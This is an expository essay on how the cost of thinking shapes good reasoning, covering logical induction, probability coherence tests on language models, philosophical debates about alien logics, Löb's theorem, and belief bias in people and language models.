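The best method of reasoning depends on the cost of thinking, even when the problem and the goal are the same. For example, the right answer to a problem might be worth 10 dollars. A careful method finds it 90 per cent of the time and takes ten minutes, while a quick rule finds it 70 per cent of the time and takes one minute. If a minute is worth 50 cents, the careful method is worth 9 − 5 = 4 dollars and the quick rule 7 − 0.5 = 6.50 dollars, so the quick rule is better. For a machine that can do a minute's worth of human thinking for a cent, the careful method is better, because it is worth 8.90 dollars and the quick rule 6.99.

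On this view, many human biases are side effects of sensible shortcuts. People tend to consider only a few possible outcomes, often the best and the worst, which may help explain fear of flying and the appeal of lotteries. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this could be a good use of limited attention, because extreme outcomes matter most.

A researcher who can revise the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes may be able to make almost any habit look efficient. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and that the approach is a method for building models of the mind, not a new standard for judging it. They also report that in experiments that reward quick and accurate judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people collect more information than is optimal before they answer.

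Griffiths names three human limits that machines need not share: a lifetime gives a person less than a million hours of experience, each person has one brain of fixed power, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain directly into another. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion pieces of text, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers can also copy whatever one system learns into another. Machines do have other constraints. *Less is More* (2025) points out that language models owe their apparent speed to heavy parallel computing and to training that can last for weeks.

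The Rubik's cube shows the difference. Computers have found that no scrambled cube needs more than 20 moves to solve, but the table of shortest solutions has little structure and is too big for anyone to memorise. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A short booklet can explain their method. Griffiths argues that minds divide problems into intermediate goals because they can't plan all the way to the end, and that intelligence doesn't require it.

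A machine with different limits should therefore use different shortcuts and make different mistakes from people. Someone who knew its limits could predict some of these mistakes. For example, they could predict that a machine with a vast memory but little time will do worst on problems unlike any it has stored. Griffiths also expects machines to resemble people where they face the same constraints, such as when software has to learn a new user's habits from a few examples.

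Language models are a poor test of this prediction because they can pick up human shortcuts from their training text. The larger models that answered Bini and colleagues' probability questions correctly fit the prediction, since mistakes that come from too little calculation should disappear when calculation takes less effort. But these models may equally have learned the correct answers from textbooks.

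### Logical induction

Bounded optimality defines the best program for a given machine, but it doesn't directly specify how confident the machine should be in a claim it has not had time to check. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for this by weakening the requirement that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against a reasoner. Their version covers only opponents with limited computing time.

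"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share, so a price of 75 cents means a credence of 0.75. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process of proof adds theorems to a public list, as a community of mathematicians might do by submitting proofs for a computer to check.

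A trader is a program that tries to profit from bad prices. Each day it reads the price history and chooses what to buy and sell. Its running time on day $n$ can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. Traders can therefore run for longer as time goes on, but they can't use methods whose running time grows exponentially.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears on the list, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever, though it never risked more than it had spent before the proof appeared.

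Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by valuing a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that makes the theorems proved so far true and respects the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader with limited running time exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

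This definition covers sentences that nobody can prove or disprove. Suppose mathematicians prove "A or B", but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, spending 5 dollars in total. Every permitted assignment makes at least one of A and B true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would only predict which sentences have proofs, whereas this method also gives sensible probabilities to unprovable sentences.

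Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist, and gave an algorithm for one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, includes more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combination has nothing to gain. This requires each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so it would trade at every price. If its orders change smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

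A logical inductor learns patterns before anyone can prove that they hold. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long to run that the proof of its thousandth output will not appear for centuries. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that its $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2. Then the reasoner's credence in $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches certainty:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

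If its prices kept dropping well below 1 dollar, a trader could buy shares at each drop, wait for the proofs and repeat this forever. For similar reasons, its credence that a distant digit of π is a 7 approaches 0.1, provided that the digits are hard to predict. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all of this from the one criterion, which is good evidence that it describes something important about reasoning.

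A logical inductor's guarantees concern only the long run. Its credences fit together perfectly after infinite time, and the proofs give only poor bounds on how long it takes to get close. Someone could replace its first million days of prices with nonsense and it would still meet the criterion, because no trader can gain without limit from a finite number of days. The algorithm is also far too slow to use and doesn't select which questions to work on, so it would be little help to a machine with an hour to make a decision.

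No computable reasoner can have every property that logicians might want. For example, they might want a reasoner to become certain of a true generalisation about numbers as it checks more and more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no program can do this for every such generalisation while its beliefs also become fully consistent in the limit. Two well-designed machines might therefore give up different properties and could disagree about mathematics for as long as they ran.

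The criterion suggests that people would find few mistakes to exploit in a superintelligence's beliefs because they have less computing power, while a still more capable machine might find many. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, but applied to beliefs.

### Whether language models' probabilities fit together

Researchers can test how far current systems fall short of the axioms by asking for several related probabilities and checking whether they agree. In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with the law of total probability:

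$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close. A model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the paper being careful. It gives the closure a probability of 0.9 if the paper is careful and 0.2 if it is careless. Its probability of closure should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If it answers 0.5 when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent. A bookmaker could sell it a ticket that pays $1 if the factory closes for 50 cents, then buy the same ticket back for 41 cents in two parts, one covering the case where the paper is careful and the other the case where it is careless.

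Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The log-odds of 0.5 are 0 and those of 0.41 are about −0.36, so the gap here is about 0.36. On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large as a move from 33 to 50 per cent.

Potash gave seven leading models short sets of records, such as the track records of news sources or an inspection log for a faulty pump. The models had to infer the hidden factor, such as whether a source was careful. They answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. He also asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish conflicting judgements, where the gap is +0.3 every time, from unstable answers, where it might be +0.3 with one wording and −0.3 with another. The table gives his results, with the gaps in log-odds.

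| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

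(The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because Potash calculated it on a smaller set of questions, with a formula that gives large gaps extra weight.)

The two best models were off by only about 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from answers that varied between attempts, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's persisted. A system that combines many such judgements, as Bengio's Scientist AI would, can't remove a persistent error by asking again. There is clear evidence of a persistent gap for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 83 test cases.

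All seven models did well when a question stated every number and needed only a simple calculation. They did worst when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and judge a claim made up of several parts. People often overrate the probability that several things are all true, compared with the probability of each. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to do the same, but Gemini tended to underrate it. This variety somewhat supports the prediction that machines will make different mistakes from people, though Potash attributes it to differences in how developers trained the models.

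One of DeepSeek's mistakes resembles a failure of logical omniscience, because the model had all the premises but did not draw the conclusion. The question was what fraction of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. Slow charging worked better on batteries from the older of two production lines, and technicians had mostly used it on those. DeepSeek correctly gave every probability needed for the calculation, and together they implied an answer of 0.605. Its direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly.

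The two most consistent models reasoned least, though that comparison mixes systems from different developers. Potash therefore also compared different wordings of the same question within each model, and found no link between reasoning length and the size of the gap. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding about longer attempts, because they compared repeated answers to one question, while Potash compared answers to related questions. Potash did not vary how much reasoning each model was allowed, so the effect of allowing more remains untested.

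Models tended to be further from the truth on questions where the gap between their answers was large. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. The gap is still useful, because a system can compare its own answers without knowing the correct one. A superintelligence could run such checks on any important decision, although it could never check all its beliefs against one another. It would also need to know which answer to correct. When the answers disagreed widely, the calculated probability was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini, but only 28 per cent for Haiku.

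## Whether a mind could follow a different logic

The axioms of probability assume a particular logic. Someone who gives rain a credence of 0.4 and no rain a credence of 0.4 would sell a bookmaker a $1 ticket on each for 40 cents. The seller is sure to lose 20 cents, but only because it must either rain or not rain, so one ticket has to pay out. A mind with a different logic might therefore hold beliefs that look incoherent to people but break none of its own rules. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether such a mind is possible.

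### Frege's aliens

In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege attacked philosophers, in particular Benno Erdmann, who treated the laws of logic as facts about human psychology. On their view, the law that every object is identical with itself only describes what people cannot help believing. Frege replied that this replaces the law with a different claim, since the law mentions neither people nor dates, and that a claim can be true even if everybody believes it is false.

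Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He thought his opponents could say only that those laws hold for those beings and ours hold for us. He himself would say that we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma for Frege's opponent. If the opponent claims that the aliens' judgements conflict with ours, he is already using logic, because two judgements conflict only when one rules out the other. If he claims only that the aliens make different noises, he has not shown that they disagree with us, or given any reason to believe that they think at all.

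Conant doubts that this argument's conclusion, that illogical thought is impossible, makes sense. We can deny that something exists only if we understand what it would be. If "illogical thought" describes nothing, then neither does "illogical thought is impossible". Descartes hoped to avoid this problem. He believed that God could have made contradictions true, and that our minds can touch this fact without grasping it, as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms around it. Conant, following Wittgenstein, thinks there is no such fact to touch. In *The Logical Alien*, Strandberg (2021) writes that, for Conant, the question of whether there could be a logical alien deserves neither a yes nor a no, because those who raise it have not made clear what they mean.

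Conant's essay led to a volume of more than a thousand pages, also called *The Logical Alien* (2020), in which other philosophers respond to him and he replies. One of them, Barry Stroud, reads Frege as allowing that such aliens could exist and denying only that we could understand them. Bueno (2023), in *Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?*, also sets out Stroud's more general point. Even if nobody could think without the laws of logic, it would not follow that the laws had to be true. (Nobody can think without oxygen, but there might have been no oxygen.)

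Nicola Spinelli's review, *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, points out that Conant's conclusion depends on the assumption that understanding a thought means knowing what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. The philosopher Edmund Husserl disagreed. Nobody can see or picture a round square, but we can wonder whether there are any and conclude that there are not, whereas a string of words such as "but or home" gives us nothing to wonder about. Husserl's view fits mathematical practice better, since mathematicians routinely suppose that there is a largest prime number to show that there isn't one, and they understand what they are supposing. So it seems reasonable to ask whether a capable mind could share none of our logic, even if the answer is no.

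### Quine and Davidson on interpretation

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that anyone who appears to deny a basic law of logic has probably been mistranslated. Suppose a linguist finds that the members of a tribe accept sentences of the form "q ka bu q". If she translates "ka" as "and" and "bu" as "not", they believe a contradiction. Quine held that their acceptance of the sentence is overwhelming evidence against her translation. We reason the same way in our own language. When a friend answers "yes and no" when asked whether she enjoyed a party, we assume she enjoyed part of it.

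Quine applied this to logicians as well. If someone began to use "and" by everyone else's rules for "or", he would have swapped two words without discovering anything about logic. Similarly, a logician who accepts some sentences of the form "p and not p", without accepting every other sentence as a result, no longer means negation by "not", so he hasn't denied the law of non-contradiction.

Quine argued that when someone seems to believe a contradiction, a bad translation is the more likely explanation. He did not claim that nobody could believe one. In *Resolving Quine's Conflict*, Bryant (2017) notes that the argument works for whatever logic the translator starts with. A translator with an unusual logic would have the same reason to read it into us, so the argument can't show that every mind must share the logic in our textbooks.

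The argument from translation also applies only to communication because, as Bryant points out, someone who privately considers adopting a new rule has nobody to translate. Quine held that logic is in principle as open to revision as physics. He opposed the available alternatives because adopting them would sacrifice too much simplicity, convenience and familiarity. A superintelligence that weighed the same trade-offs could reach a different answer, since a logic that people find awkward might be easy for it to use.

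Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas in the 1970s, drew a stronger conclusion. An interpreter who has only a stranger's behaviour to go on must work out what the stranger believes and what his words mean at the same time. If the stranger says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, he may mean "rabbit", but only if he believes that he has seen one. The interpreter can start only by assuming that the stranger is right about most ordinary things and that his beliefs are largely consistent. Davidson concluded that if we cannot interpret a creature as meeting these conditions, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. A creature that meets them can still be wrong or inconsistent about particular subjects. Ravi's beliefs about taxes conflict, but we can tell that they are about taxes because so many of his other beliefs about money and governments are sensible.

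Neither argument shows that an alien logic is impossible. Davidson's shows that we could never have good grounds for calling something a mind if its thinking was illogical throughout. It rules out such a mind only if we also assume that we could in principle interpret anything that has thoughts, and someone who believes in minds beyond human understanding will reject that assumption. Bueno similarly concludes that logical aliens either use a logic we can study, which is unproblematic, or think in ways we could not recognise as logical.

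Observers could interpret what a superintelligence does as well as what it says. Suppose a machine produces text that nobody can decipher, but also designs bridges that stay up. Whatever the text means, the machine has to distinguish beams that will hold from beams that won't. If it treated the same beam as both, its bridges would start to fall. An observer could take the intentional stance, attributing beliefs to the machine based on what it builds, and those beliefs would be mostly consistent. This is a better reason than translation to expect some common logic, though it only covers subjects where mistakes have consequences.

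### The tortoise and the notebook

Even a mind that accepts all our premises might not draw our conclusions. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two claims about a triangle:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, or that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this conditional as a further premise, C. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. But the Tortoise still does not accept Z, because he has not granted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this down as D, and the Tortoise still does not accept Z. Months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

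Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. Accepting a rule means being disposed to move from some beliefs to another, rather than holding an additional belief. A computer's memory could contain A, B, C and a million more premises, but the computer would draw no conclusion until a program acted on them. Conant notes that Frege wrote his system's rules of inference in ordinary German because he thought its notation could not express them.

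Yudkowsky has argued on similar grounds that no argument compels every possible mind. However good the argument, engineers could in principle build a machine that takes in every step and then fails to draw the conclusion, or draws the opposite one. This is true, but it has little bearing on superintelligence, because most of these machines would be useless. Achilles advises a reader who won't accept the inference to give up Euclid and take to football, but that reader would be bad at football too. He could believe that the ball was coming towards him and that he should move if it was, and still not move.

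Capable minds are therefore likely to share some rules because minds without those rules fail, not because they could be persuaded to adopt them. This leaves room for disagreement about which rules are best.

### Logics that people already use

Logicians have developed many alternatives to classical logic, the kind in most textbooks. Intuitionistic logic comes from mathematicians who held that a mathematical claim is true only if there is a proof of it. On their view, a proof of "P or Q" has to supply a proof of P or a proof of Q. They therefore reject the law of excluded middle, that every claim is either true or false, because many claims have neither a proof nor a disproof. They also reject this inference, which classical logic accepts:

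$$\text{It is not the case that not-}P.\ \text{Therefore, } P.$$

To an intuitionist, the premise means that any disproof of P would lead to a contradiction, and this does not prove P.

The difference affects real proofs. Consider whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can ever be rational. Let $x$ be $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$. If $x$ is rational, the answer is yes, because $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational. If $x$ is irrational, we can raise it to the power $\sqrt{2}$:

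$$x^{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2$$

The answer is again yes. A classical mathematician is satisfied, but an intuitionist objects that the argument never establishes which case holds, so it does not produce an example. (Other proofs do.)

Paraconsistent logics are designed for reasoning from contradictory information. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a payroll database records both that Maria is a manager and that she is not. The first record implies that Maria is a manager or the moon is made of cheese. Combined with the second record, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. A paraconsistent logic has to reject a step in this argument. The philosopher Graham Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true, rejects the last step. If "Maria is a manager" is both true and false, both premises of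 that step are true, but its conclusion may still be false.

The step Priest rejects has the same form as the inference that Ann was at the concert, because she was at the museum or the concert and wasn't at the museum. Someone who refused to draw that conclusion seemed very strange. But Priest would look for Ann at the concert too, since he accepts the inference wherever there is no contradiction to worry about. His logic differs from classical logic mainly in cases that involve contradictions, where classical logic is least useful.

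Quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed in 1936, changes the rules for "and" and "or". In classical logic, "A, and either B or C" implies "either A and B, or A and C", but this doesn't hold in quantum logic. For example, when an electron's spin points up, a measurement along the horizontal will always find it pointing left or right. Yet quantum mechanics has no state in which the spin is both up and left, or both up and right. Most physicists don't use quantum logic and describe the same facts with classical mathematics.

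Some people doubt even the law Frege used as his example. Bueno mentions "non-reflexive" logics, which allow for quantum objects to which the notion of identity does not apply. He defends logical pluralism, the view that more than one logic can be correct, perhaps for different subjects. For instance, excluded middle seems to hold for tables and chairs but may not hold for fictional characters. Shakespeare never specified Hamlet's blood type, so there may be no fact about whether it was O. A critic could reply that the limits of possible thought have never changed and that logicians have only learned more about them. Bueno thinks a pluralist can accept this.

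### Understanding a logic without sharing it

A classical reasoner can understand all these systems by building models of them. For intuitionistic logic, we can imagine a mathematician whose knowledge grows in stages. A claim P holds at a stage if she has proved it by then, and "not-P" holds if she hasn't proved P by then and never will. Suppose there are only two stages, and she proves P at the second. At the first stage, P doesn't hold because she hasn't proved it yet, and not-P doesn't hold because she will, so "P or not-P" fails. But since not-P doesn't hold at either stage, "not-not-P" holds at the first stage even though P doesn't. Each of these steps uses ordinary classical reasoning, so a classical reasoner can see why an intuitionist rejects the inference from "not-not-P" to P.

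Priest's logic needs only a table with the values true, false and both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least partly true whenever all its premises are, where "both" counts as partly true. Anyone can check that the argument about the moon is invalid by giving "Maria is a manager" the value "both" and "the moon is made of cheese" the value "false". For the simplest cases of quantum logic, a drawing is enough. Let A, B and C be three different lines through the same point on a sheet of paper. "And" means the overlap of two regions, and "or" means the smallest point, line or plane through that point that contains both. "B or C" is then the whole sheet, so "A, and either B or C" is the line A. But A overlaps with each of B and C only at the point, so "either A and B, or A and C" is just the point.

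An intuitionist can also follow a classical argument in the part of logic that deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if", by reading each conclusion P as "it is not the case that not-P". This works because a claim in that part of logic has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has an intuitionistic one. The result fits Bryant's reply to Quine's point about changing the subject. Even if two logicians mean different things by "not", they can compare their systems by relying on the rules they share, or by describing both in a third language.

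If a superintelligence used a logic of this kind, people who knew its rules could check its inferences without adopting those rules themselves. The rules might be difficult to find if nobody had written them down, and a proof with a billion steps would be hard to follow, but both problems could arise with any logic.

### What a consistent reasoner cannot prove about itself

Some limits apply to any reasoner of a certain kind, however intelligent it is. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a program can apply. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, it cannot prove that it is consistent. This is his second incompleteness theorem. The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If we write $\Box P$ for "the system has a proof of $P$" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves", his theorem is:

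$$\text{If } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove the statement "if this claim is provable in the system, then it is true" only for claims that it can already prove.

The argument relies on Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true", and suppose that the system proves $\Box P \to P$. The system can then reason as follows:

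1. Suppose that L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, by checking it.
2. L and the fact that L has a proof together imply P, so P has a proof.
3. If P has a proof, P is true. So P is true.
4. Therefore, if L has a proof, P is true. But this is L, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if there is a proof of P, then P" also proves P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". A system is consistent if it has no proof that 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1, and would therefore be inconsistent.

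Switching to intuitionistic logic does not avoid Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because both hold for intuitionistic arithmetic as well. The theorems don't apply to an inconsistent system, but its proof of its own consistency would be worthless. Adding an axiom that the old system is consistent creates a new system that cannot prove its own consistency either. Each further axiom of this kind has the same result, much as Achilles must keep adding premises to his notebook in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

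This matters for a machine that wants to build a successor. Suppose the machine acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and it designs a faster machine that follows the same policy and uses the same formal system. Before switching the new machine on, it would try to prove that any action the new machine proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, so it can't give the successor general approval. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could then approve only machines with still weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

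The obstacle is serious only for a machine that requires proof. Such a machine could still check its successor's proofs as they arrived, which is usually much faster than finding them, but it would then have to stay involved. A machine that accepts good evidence has more freedom. Mathematicians trust the standard axioms of set theory without a consistency proof from more secure assumptions, partly because a century of use has produced no contradiction. Similarly, the logical inductors designed by Garrabrant and colleagues can reason about ordinary arithmetic without ever becoming certain that it is consistent. They do become confident that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length can increase very quickly from day to day.

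A superintelligence could be consistent and could prove a great deal about weaker systems. But if it reasons by fixed rules of this kind, its confidence in those rules as a whole must come from something other than a proof within them, as ours does.

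## How people and language models judge arguments

If Ann is at either the museum or the concert, and she isn't at the museum, almost anyone can work out that she is at the concert. Most people get slightly harder problems wrong, even if they accept every rule needed to solve them. Language models learn from what people write, so we might expect them to make the same mistakes.

### Four cards and a walking whale

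The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these problems in the 1960s. Four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides show 7, an even number, a capital D and a small d. Someone claims that every card with an odd number has a capital letter on its other side. Which cards must you turn over to check the claim?

The answer is 7 and d. Only an odd number paired with a small letter would break the rule, and only these two cards could turn out to be such a pair. People commonly choose 7 and D, but D can't break the rule, because even numbers can have capitals too. Fewer than 10 per cent of people choose the right pair, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026).

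Wason thought people look for cards that would confirm the rule. Later experimenters tested this by adding a "not", so that cards with odd numbers must *not* have capitals. Someone looking for confirmation should now choose d. People still tend to choose 7 and D, which happens to be correct this time. They seem to pick whatever the rule mentions and ignore the "not", a habit psychologists call matching bias.

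People do much better when the rule is about a duty. Given the rule that a nurse must wear gloves whenever blood is spilled, people are more likely to see that they should check the case with blood and the case without gloves. Yet this problem has the same logical form as the one with the letters, so a mind that relied on form alone would find the two equally easy.

People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, but people often reject such arguments because they know the conclusion is false. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". The flaw is easier to see in "all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects", which has the same form. Psychologists call this influence belief bias, and researchers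 who study language models often call it a content effect.

### Two explanations of the errors

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) describes dual-process theory as the most influential explanation of belief bias. On this theory, people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. They intuitively accept the argument about roses because its conclusion sounds right, and they correct the mistake only if they make the effort to deliberate.

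The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. On their view, people reasoning alone mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe, so thinking harder may only help them justify it better. They are more critical of other people's arguments, which would explain why groups that discuss Wason's card problem solve it far more often than individuals do.

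If people make these errors because they put in too little effort, a machine that can easily put in more should make fewer of them. If the errors come from what reasoning evolved to do, a machine without that evolutionary history might not make them at all. Language models don't have that history, but they may still make the errors because they learned from the writing of people who often wanted to persuade someone.

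### Belief bias in language models

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, most of them like the one about whales. They wrote 40 originals and made three variants of each by replacing the main terms with nonsense words, swapping the premises, or both. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it didn't.

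Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points across all 14, but it was under 2 points for each of the four most accurate models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Belief-bias gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | +0.8 |
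| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | +31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | +46.9 |

The large gaps are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted all the nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, logic and belief agreed on 82 arguments, of which 64 were invalid, and conflicted on 78, of which only 20 were invalid. A program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 per cent on the arguments where they agreed and 26 per cent on the others, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored what the arguments said. Llama 3.2 3B rejected most of the valid arguments, so much of its gap probably comes from a general tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, which lowers its gap.

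The results for the strongest models are more informative. These models make hardly any mistakes, including on arguments like the one about whales, so their gap has to be small and adds little information beyond their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time when nonsense words replaced the real ones.

Poddar and colleagues asked the models only whether each conclusion followed, but also scored the same answers by whether the conclusion was believable. Average accuracy was 81.7 per cent for validity and 56.2 per cent for believability, and they concluded that the models struggle to judge plausibility. However, the right answer about validity matches the label for believability in just 82 of the 160 cases, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51 per cent on believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7 per cent. Its low score shows that it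 answered the question about validity, and doesn't measure whether it can tell which conclusions are believable.

### How models confuse validity with plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested validity and plausibility separately. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and measured the content effect by comparing the accuracy $A$ of a model's validity judgements on four groups:

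$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

Here "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 0, so this measure avoids the problem with the nonsense words. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it correctly labelled every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with a false one. It correctly labelled 98 per cent of invalid arguments with a false conclusion and 67.5 per cent of those with a true one. The differences are about 0.39 and 0.31, and their average is 0.348.

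They then looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the state just before each answer. They averaged the states for arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other:

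$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$$

The resulting direction points from "invalid" towards "valid". The researchers found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements, such as "Some dogs are cats", were true. Adding or subtracting a task's direction in the later layers reversed nearly all of the model's answers on that task.

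The two directions were alike, with a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the researchers examined most closely, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The validity direction had much less in common with directions for other two-way choices, such as whether a request was harmful. Adding the plausibility direction while a model was judging validity often changed its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of plausibility. This is good evidence that the overlap helps to cause the bias. Models whose two directions were more alike also tended to have larger content effects.

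Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the confusion comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. A model trained on few arguments like the one about whales may not learn the difference between "follows" and "is true".

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect, which fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. But across the models, the two directions remained about as similar as before. Reasoning seems to help a model reach the right answer without separating the two ideas. This resembles the way deliberation overrides intuition in dual-process theory, although the mechanisms may have nothing in common.

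Reasoning doesn't always help this much. Poddar and colleagues found no significant benefit from asking models to think step by step, but they also told the models to answer in exactly one word, which may have left no room for the steps. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on short arguments about duties, and step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84 to 85 per cent. One of GPT-4o's supposed mistakes was to reject the conclusion that someone who must look after their health can choose to do so. Many people would reject it too, because something you must do is not a choice.

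### Whether stronger models leave human habits behind

Weaker models often make a human error that the strongest models rarely make, which suggests that as models improve, they follow the formal standard more closely and reason less like people. This doesn't show that greater capability must have this effect, because developers often reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where formal reasoning helps. A comparison of 14 models from different developers can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of general ability.

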